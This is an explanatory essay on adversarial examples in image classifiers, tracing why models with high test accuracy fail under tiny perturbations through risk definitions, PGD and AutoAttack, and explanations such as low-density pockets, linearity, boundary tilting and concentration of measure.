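# Good average generalisation and poor adversarial robustness: the role of low-density inputs

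## Average error, worst-case error and low-density inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and good ones are right on nearly all ordinary test inputs. But they are easy to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers first described this effect in deep networks in 2013, and others have since found it in speech recognition, question answering and malware detection.

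RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against such attacks, shows how large the gap can be. In one of its tables for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. That figure drops to 0.0% when an attacker can change every colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The top-ranked defended network in April 2026 scored 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% with one.

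One explanation for why models generalise well on average but lack adversarial robustness is that mistakes on very rare inputs barely affect the average score. A model can therefore do very well on average and very badly on rare inputs, and slightly altered photographs may be rare in this sense. Testing this explanation requires defining what the average is taken over, what "worst case" means, and which kind of rarity is involved.

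### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Learning theorists usually assume that inputs and their correct labels come at random from one fixed probability distribution, the data distribution D. Nobody can write down D for photographs. Researchers have a finite sample from it, part of which they use for training and part for testing. For a model with parameters θ, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the model's answer on input x is when the correct label is y. The standard risk is the average loss over D:

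R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The letter E stands for expectation, an average in which every input counts in proportion to its probability. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that a training algorithm has no access to D, so it minimises the average loss over the training examples instead. The model generalises well if its loss is also low on fresh draws from D. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the standard risk is the probability of an error. Standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, estimates one minus that risk.

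Adversarial risk lets an attacker act before the model receives the input. The attacker may add a perturbation δ to x, as long as its size does not exceed a perturbation budget ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the resulting risk in the form that most later work uses:

Rₐ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

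The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Image experiments mostly use the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and sometimes the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. For each x, the maximum is the highest loss within the small ball of radius ε around it. The expectation averages these maximum losses over D.

Adversarial risk is never smaller than standard risk, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged (δ = 0). The worst loss in the ball around each input is therefore at least the loss at the input itself, and the same inequality holds on average. The two risks are equal at ε = 0. With the right-or-wrong loss, one minus the adversarial risk is the probability that the model gives x's correct label to every point within ε of x. Robust accuracy estimates this probability as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies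 correctly after the strongest perturbation the evaluation can find.

Consider a model that labels every natural image correctly but has, right beside each one, a single altered copy that it gets wrong and that never occurs in nature. Its standard risk is 0 and its adversarial risk is 1, because standard risk weights the altered copy by its own probability, which is zero, while adversarial risk weights it by the probability of the natural image next to it. More generally, adversarial examples are compatible with good generalisation as long as their total probability under the data distribution is small, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

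Worst-case risk is the largest loss anywhere on the support of D, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, pointed out that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any given input, which is a problem wherever even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. They treated adversarial risk as a workable stand-in for worst-case risk, since searching a small ball around known inputs is much easier than searching the whole space. Their formula lets the attacker move only to points within the support of D, whereas Mądry and colleagues allow every point in the ball. An altered image that no camera could produce therefore counts against the model only under Mądry's definition. In practice the attacks of both groups search the whole ball, because nobody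 has a reliable way to tell where the support ends.

### What a test set cannot show

Suppose that a model fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs from D, and that its developers test it on 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1, and about nine in ten such test sets would contain none. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with the same calculation for rare misbehaviour in chatbots. If a failure has probability p, the expected number among N independent samples is Np, so direct testing finds few or no failures when they are rare.

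A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Zero failures in 10,000 images therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.03%, which is thirty times the rate in the example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 images without a failure. Medical statisticians call this formula the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to side effects that never appeared in a drug trial, and warns that their absence does not make the drug free of them. Real image classifiers do make mistakes in testing (94.78% accuracy on 10,000 images leaves 522 errors), so for them the bound applies to particular kinds of failure that did not occur in the test.

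Scale makes this worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that failed on 1 in 100,000 queries would fail 10,000 times per billion. Evaluation can miss these failures even if test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

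The failures discussed so far are ones that someone might meet by chance. A test set is even less likely to contain an adversarial example, since the chance that a random draw from D is one particular altered photograph is practically zero. Sampling at random near an ordinary image does not help much either. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that for most networks, random noise must have very large variance to change the answer, although a tiny adversarial perturbation exists for virtually any input. An attacker who searches for such perturbations finds that the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network fails next to essentially every test image. Ten thousand images are plenty for measuring that failure rate, so the uncertainty in a robust accuracy figure comes mostly from the quality of the search.

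### Three meanings of "low density"

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it describes regions. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that in continuous, high-dimensional data every individual point has an exponentially small probability, so the probability of a single image tells us little, even for the most ordinary photograph. Researchers who write that models fail in low-density regions may mean any of three things.

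An input may be improbable under the data distribution itself. *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021), which uses density in this sense, proposes that the space of possible inputs contains large regions outside the support of D, and that a model's decision boundaries there (the surfaces where its answer switches from one class to another) do not affect its accuracy but strongly affect its robustness. The ideal boundary would be as far from the support as possible, but ordinary training does not favour such a boundary. A common photograph of a cat with a faint, precisely calculated pattern added may well be improbable in this sense, because cameras do not produce such patterns, even though the result is very close to a common image. Whether such images really have low density has to be measured.

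A region may also contain few examples in the training sample. This depends on which examples were drawn, and a different sample would have different gaps. A region with probability 1 in 50,000 has no examples in about 37% of random training sets of 50,000 images. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several works that find adversarial examples commonly in low-density regions of the training set. The usual explanation is that a model cannot learn an accurate boundary from so few points.

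Finally, an input may belong to a rare subpopulation of natural inputs. Feldman models each class as a mixture of distinct groups with very different frequencies. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and setting, and a few of these combinations are common while many are rare. The groups need not match any category a person would name. A sharp, correctly labelled picture of an unusual bird seen from below is a natural input from a rare group. Feldman's theory of this "long tail" concerns errors on natural inputs, with no attacker involved.

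An input can have low density because it belongs to a rare subpopulation, because the training sample has few examples near it, or because the data distribution D gives it almost no probability. These cases overlap, since members of rare subpopulations usually have few training examples near them. But a perturbed copy of a common cat photograph is very close to well-sampled images and doesn't show a rare kind of cat. Collecting more natural photographs will eventually fill gaps in the sample and add more members of rare subpopulations, but it will hardly ever produce the perturbed image if D gives it almost no probability. To cover such images, developers have to generate them deliberately and train on them.

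### Adversarial training, PGD and AutoAttack

Adversarial training does this. Where ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training examples, adversarial training looks for the parameters that minimise the adversarial risk:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that perturbation. In practice, the training program attacks each image in a small batch, updates the network to reduce its loss on the attacked images, and repeats this with the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which such an update also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues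 found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is still the standard attack. For a given image x with label y and the ℓ∞ norm, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point in the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
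3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball, so that any pixel now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and keep the final image.

(The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Their wide network reached 95.2% standard accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, which made it much more robust, with 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Architecture does not account for the loss of standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) pairs each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design and still shows a substantial loss. Training against a weak attack does not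 work, since networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on large one-step perturbations resisted those but showed no robustness to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing worse perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations, at least on the models they trained. PGD can fail badly on other defences, though, and because a failed attack looks just like a robust model, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. When Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, with a method that needs no gradients, the defence's measured accuracy fell from 75% to under 10%.

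AutoAttack is the field's usual safeguard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many PGD failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient can vanish numerically when a model is extremely confident. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one of them with a loss that avoids the vanishing gradient. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy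 of one defence on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it misses some adversarial examples. RobustBench lists the best known result in a separate column, which shows that one CIFAR-10 defence with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack has only 7.40% under a longer attack.

### Does rarity explain the gap?

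A network with 94.78% standard accuracy makes all its mistakes on inputs with a total probability of about 5%. Naturally occurring adversarial examples are among these inputs, so together they must be rare. This follows from the accuracy figure alone, and it explains only how high standard accuracy and poor adversarial robustness can coexist.

Errors can have a small total probability without lying in low-density regions, because the probability of a region is the integral of the density over its volume. Errors may be improbable because they lie where natural images rarely fall, or because they form thin slivers that pass through high-density regions. The low-density explanation requires that the errors lie where natural images are rare, and also that the model goes wrong there because data are scarce.

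The cause of adversarial examples is still an open question, with rival explanations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They took an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% standard and 0% robust accuracy and sampled images that it assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

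Like the low-density account, this one implies that nearly all of the region a network classifies as a cat must lie where there are no natural images. But it attributes adversarial vulnerability to the size of that region rather than to a shortage of cat images in particular parts of input space. A correlation across 18 networks cannot establish that cause either.

Evidence on where failures occur and what changes them would distinguish between the accounts. If a scarcity of training data is the cause, adversarial examples should lie in regions of measurably lower density than the original images, and images from sparsely sampled regions should be easier to attack than common ones. Adding data or training weight in those regions should also raise robust accuracy more than adding the same amount elsewhere.

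## The idea that rare errors lie near every ordinary input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced both the term "adversarial example" and the low-density explanation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers at the time tended to assume that a network that labels an image correctly also gives the right label to every image very close to it, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what the picture shows. Szegedy and colleagues tested that assumption by searching for exceptions.

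### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and the condition on the pixels keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) instead. The loss L is low when the network gives the label l, and the constant c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to find the best r for a given c, then searched over c for a perturbation only just large enough to change the label.

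"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a search for small changes that make a network misclassify an image. The search was run on small MNIST networks, a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube, and AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). It found a very similar image with the wrong label for every sample tried. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

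The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. One of the MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each and a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 raised its error on the training images from 0% to 100%, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on them. This comparison slightly overstates the network's robustness to noise, because the network had already fitted the training images perfectly. In a second experiment on test images, noise of 0.1 gave error rates of 2.6% to 2.8%, against about 2% with no distortion.

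Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether these errors were specific to one training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and one network on the second, and fed each network the perturbed test images made for the others. An adversarial example "transfers" if it also fools a model other than the one it was made for. Minimal perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in the other network trained on the same half. They caused an error rate of only 5.9% in the network trained on the other half, not far above the 2.4% caused by noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% for the network trained on the same half and 43% for the one trained on the other half. Across all pairs trained on different halves, the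 enlarged perturbations caused error rates of 22% to 50%.

This left them with a puzzle: how can a network be right on 98% of test digits and wrong right beside every one of them? They suggested that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability, so that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet form a set that is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. They described these inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, and admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur. (They also compared their search to hard-negative mining, in which developers retrain a model on examples it gets wrong.)

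"Dense" here is a topological term, unrelated to probability density. A set of numbers is dense if every interval, however short, contains a member of the set. A dense set can still have a total probability of zero.

### A classifier that is wrong only on the rational numbers

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves as the conjecture describes. It decides whether a real number is positive or negative, and it answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one (a ratio of two whole numbers).

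This classifier's average error, or standard risk, is zero. The rational numbers are countable, so we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length η/2, the second with one of length η/4, the third with one of length η/8, and so on. These intervals have a total length of at most η, which can be as small as we like, so the rationals have total length zero. A number drawn from any distribution with a density is therefore rational with probability zero.

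But every interval contains a rational number, so for any nonzero x and any budget ε > 0, the classifier misclassifies some rational number that is within ε of x and has the same sign. The adversarial risk is therefore 1 at every positive budget.

Statisticians discussing the work of Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 raised the same possibility. Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* record one participant's remark that always being wrong on a dense subset would not affect the risk. Shalizi agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that there is "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

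A real network cannot reproduce the example exactly. Its scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong class has the highest score at one image, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that image. Each error therefore belongs to a region with nonzero volume. The conjecture could still hold, since a classifier could be wrong on all of the small covering intervals above, with a total length of at most η, and still have an error next to every number. But that takes infinitely many intervals, and a ReLU network such as AlexNet has only finitely many error regions because it computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces. This leaves a weaker claim to test, that a network has a great many small, separate error regions, scattered so that one lies within a small distance of nearly every natural image.

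### Are the errors in scattered pockets?

Tanay and Griffin mainly object that the conjecture does not explain why training would produce a decision rule anything like the one in their example. Szegedy and colleagues pointed only to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, which shows that a network could represent such a rule but gives no reason to expect training to find it.

Transfer is also hard to explain if the errors lie in random pockets, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each network had its own randomly placed pockets, an image from one network's pocket would cause errors in a second network no more often than a random change of the same size, which gave an error rate of about 2.7% at size 0.1. Adversarial images transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data caused error rates of 22% to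 50%. Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial digits made for a deep network, and when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, object that researchers have read too much into transfer. Many took it as evidence that adversarial examples do not come from overfitting, on the assumption that overfitting is random and differs from model to model. Large models trained on the same kind of data by the same procedure may overfit in the same way. This is a fair point, but it saves the overfitting explanation and not the random pockets. (Another explanation of transfer is that models share non-robust features, which are faint patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation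 can reverse.)

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the error regions directly. They took 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times, and checked whether the wrong label survived. Completely escaping the wrong label took noise much stronger than the perturbation that had created the image. The errors therefore occupy real volume, since noise would have removed the wrong label at once if they were isolated points or very thin pockets. The regions around the original images were even more stable under noise.

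In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) searched around each MNIST image for as many perturbations as possible that fooled a network and were all at right angles to one another. They found 44 on average for a fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For convolutional networks they found 15 directions, of which about 2 transferred. The perturbations had a length of up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, three times the minimal size that Szegedy and colleagues found.

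Tramèr and colleagues also explain why lengthening a perturbation helps it transfer between networks. In the adversarial direction, one network's decision boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, while the boundaries of two networks were only about 0.32 apart. A minimal perturbation ends just beyond the first network's boundary and often falls short of the second's, but a slightly longer one crosses both.

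Adversarial examples seem to lie in the same connected region as ordinary images with the same predicted label, rather than in isolated pockets. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, paired an ordinary ImageNet photograph with an image of something else that they had perturbed until the network gave it the same label. They looked for a continuous path between the two along which the label never changed, and found one for all 1,000 pairs. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether such regions have holes. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that all kept that label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers.

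Both experiments check labels at sampled points, and neither can exclude small isolated error regions that no attack has found. A connected region can also be very narrow in places. But the adversarial examples found so far appear to lie in large connected regions that come close to natural images, which is evidence against small, scattered ones. The experiments do not test the other half of the conjecture, that these regions have very low probability.

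### Linearity and broad error regions

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mechanism that needs no strange decision rule. Consider a linear classifier, which gives each input value xᵢ a weight wᵢ and decides by the sign of the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Adding a perturbation η changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, no product can be larger than ε|wᵢ|, and every product reaches that limit when ηᵢ is ε times the sign of wᵢ. The largest possible change is therefore

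ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. If the average absolute weight is m, this equals εmn. The change per pixel is never more than ε, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels n. The attack succeeds on x if ε‖w‖₁ is larger than the size of the score s(x).

A linear model can be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack. If its weights have size 0.1 and each pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image can change by up to 0.1, the worst perturbation moves the score by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. The effects of a random pattern of +0.1 and −0.1 changes mostly cancel, so it typically moves the score by about 0.28, which is 28 times less.

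The argument also predicts the shape of the error regions. A perturbation succeeds if it pushes the score past zero, and all such perturbations fill one side of a flat surface. If a perturbation works, so will a longer one in the same direction and many others that point roughly the same way. The same perturbation also works on many images. Because models trained on different samples of the same data learn similar weights, their error regions should overlap, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

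Goodfellow and colleagues approximated a deep network's loss as linear near x and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one large step, whereas PGD takes many smaller ones. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and gave a deep network an error of 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easily visible. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network had an error of 87.15%. When they moved one image along the attack direction, the network misclassified it over a wide range of step sizes.

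Goodfellow and colleagues also place errors at points with low probability under the data distribution, and compare a classifier that works on natural inputs to a Potemkin village. But they think correct answers occupy only a thin region around the data and errors fill most of the rest, rather than forming tiny pockets in a mostly correct space. In one test, a network trained on digits assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98.35% of 10,000 images of pure random noise. On this account, the errors come from how the model extrapolates and need not come from a shortage of training examples.

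Tanay and Griffin dispute the argument that high dimension makes a classifier vulnerable. The change in the score caused by a perturbation grows with the dimension n, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes, and making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation of about 0.16 per pixel at both. More pixels help the attacker only if the perturbation's effect on the score grows faster than the useful signal.

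They also built two classes of image on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey and then towards the other colour, and a person would see the same change. So linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, although this case is very artificial.

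Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether deep networks are linear between an image and its adversarial copy. Their method divides the straight line between two images into the exact segments on which a network is linear. The line to an image made by the fast gradient sign method crossed many segments, and usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Using the gradient at the original image to approximate the gradient along the line gave an average error of over 250%. Adversarially trained networks were also more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that too much linearity causes vulnerability. These results rule out the strict version of that theory for the small networks they tested. But one gradient step still fools most undefended networks, so a looser version remains plausible,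 in which many small changes add up because enough of them move the score in the same direction.

### Boundary tilting

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The training data constrain the decision boundary along the directions in which they vary. Along the other directions, the boundary can tilt almost freely without changing the labels of natural inputs. If it tilts far enough, it runs nearly parallel to the data and very close to them.

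Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose that the inputs are centred on zero and have a variance of 1 in the horizontal direction and 0.000001 in the vertical one, so that they form a very thin horizontal strip. The correct label is the sign of the horizontal coordinate, and the ideal boundary is a vertical line through the middle. Now tilt the boundary by an angle θ. For normally distributed data, the share of inputs whose label changes is

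(1/π) · arctan(√(vertical variance / horizontal variance) · tan θ).

Tanay and Griffin compute that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° off vertical changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs, while the distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. At 89°, about 1.8% of labels differ from those the vertical boundary gives, and the distance is 0.017. If the vertical variance were exactly zero, no label would change at any tilt short of 90°, and the boundary could come as close to the data as we like.

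The perturbed points are extremely improbable. With the boundary at 81°, the shortest path from (1, 0) to the wrong side runs almost straight down for about 0.15. The standard deviation of the data in that direction is 0.001, so the adversarial point is about 150 standard deviations from the data, even though it is very close to an ordinary input in Euclidean distance. A single flat boundary is enough to put low-probability errors next to nearly every input.

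Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of the boundary to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white example with pure noise, so that no rule could separate the classes properly, and trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every last example, the boundary stayed within about 3° of the line midway between the class averages. Without regularisation, the boundary turned about 87° away from that line, which let the classifier fit all the training images, including the noise. Imperceptible perturbations then fooled the classifier, and they looked like random noise, as do the perturbations that fool deep networks.

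On the MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation turned the boundary from about 4° to about 83°. Test accuracy was best at an intermediate setting, and with the weakest regularisation the classifier relied increasingly on directions in which digits barely vary. So for these linear models at least, the worst adversarial examples could be avoided without losing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin only conjecture that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, and say they do not know how to regularise such networks effectively. Their remedy failed even for linear models once they rescaled the inputs so that every direction had the same variance. The resulting classifier misclassified 1.5% of ordinary digits, yet changes of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

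Boundary tilting keeps more of the low-density idea than the linearity argument does. The errors are improbable, and they arise because the data contain almost no information about where the boundary should go in certain directions. The attacked images need not be rare, though, because the strip is as thick under its most common points as under its rarest.

Fawzi and colleagues' measurements support part of this for deep networks. They found 200 directions along which the decision boundaries of a CIFAR-10 network curve most, and the network is much more sensitive to noise in these directions than in the others. About 64% of the length of an adversarial perturbation lay within these directions, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two natural images. Attacks thus concentrate in directions along which natural images differ unusually little from one another.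 However, the boundary is strongly curved in these directions, whereas Tanay and Griffin's analysis assumes a flat one.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used images from a process the researchers controlled, so they could tell which perturbed images that process could have produced. Small pixel changes cut a network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Nearly all of the resulting adversarial examples lay outside the data manifold, the surface near which the generated images lie, and attacks confined to that surface had only a limited effect. The tilting and linearity explanations both predict this, so the result does not help us choose between them.

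## Geometry of small error sets in high dimensions

The adversarial examples researchers have examined seem to lie in large connected regions close to natural images, although natural images almost never fall inside those regions. Several theorists have argued that high-dimensional geometry alone could produce this. Under many probability distributions, any set of errors with some small probability comes close to nearly every input. If photographs follow such a distribution, a few mistakes on ordinary inputs can make a classifier vulnerable, even without scattered pockets of errors or an odd decision rule.

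### Concentration of measure

Let E be the error set of a classifier. The ε-expansion of E, written E(ε), contains every input within distance ε of some point in E. The standard risk is the probability of E, and the adversarial risk at budget ε is the probability of E(ε), as long as a change of size at most ε never alters the correct label. The robustness possible at a given error rate therefore depends on how quickly the probability of a set grows as the set expands.

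In one dimension, small error sets grow slowly when expanded. If inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the errors fill the interval from 0.99 to 1, expanding this interval by 0.01 raises its probability from 1% to 2%. Under many high-dimensional distributions, a similarly modest expansion covers almost all of the probability, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, describe it with the concentration function α(ε). Among all sets with a probability of at least one half, α(ε) is the largest probability left outside a set after it is expanded by ε. A distribution is concentrated if α(ε) is close to zero even when ε is small compared with the distance between typical inputs.

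### The Gaussian case

Suppose that an input is a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as there are colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1, so a typical input is about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. Two random inputs are about 78 apart.

Now suppose that a classifier has an error rate of 1%, and that its errors lie as far from the other inputs as possible. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, identifies the best arrangement. If E has probability μ, then

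P(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. No other error set of the same probability stays farther from the data.

Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in n dimensions and the errors are the inputs whose first coordinate, x₁, exceeds 2.33, which is about 1% of them. Any other input is 2.33 − x₁ from the nearest error. Half of all inputs have x₁ above 0 and therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% have x₁ above −2.33 and lie within 4.65. These distances do not depend on n, although the distance between typical inputs grows with √n. When n is 3,072, a perturbation of length 2.33 spread evenly over the coordinates changes each by about 0.04 standard deviations.

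Other shapes of error set leave the errors closer to the data. If the classifier is wrong on the 1% of inputs farthest from the centre, half of all inputs are within about 1.6 of an error, because the distance from the centre hardly varies between inputs. If the errors form parallel sheets 0.001 thick and 0.1 apart, their total probability is about 1%, but no input is more than 0.05 from one. The error rate thus sets an upper limit on robustness, but a classifier can be much less robust than that limit.

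The distance from most inputs to the error set is limited because independent variations in the coordinates cancel. When an input moves, its distance to the error set changes by no more than the distance moved. For standard Gaussian inputs, any quantity with this property has a standard deviation of at most 1, however many coordinates it depends on. So if the distance to the error set is zero for 1% of inputs, it cannot be large for most of the others.

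Lowering the error rate raises the ceiling very slowly:

| Error rate | Half of inputs are within | 99% of inputs are within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million removes 99.99% of the errors but only about doubles the median distance. For the median distance to reach 10, still less than a fifth of the typical distance from the centre, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻²³. Good generalisation and poor robustness therefore naturally occur together in this setting. A developer who wants more robustness must first reduce ordinary errors far beyond the point where a test set could measure the improvement. The bound applies unless the error rate is exactly zero.

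The nearby errors in this example have a small total probability but do not lie in a region of low density. Moving an input's first coordinate from 0 to 2.33 divides the density by about 15, which lowers its natural logarithm by 2.7. The log density of ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of about 39. The density of an adversarial example here is therefore typical, and a local shortage of data does not explain the error.

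### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested whether trained networks behave this way, using a task whose data distribution is known exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point came from. In most experiments the spheres had 500 dimensions.

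A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The researchers then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its original sphere after every step, so the result is always an input that the distribution can produce and its correct label never changes. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

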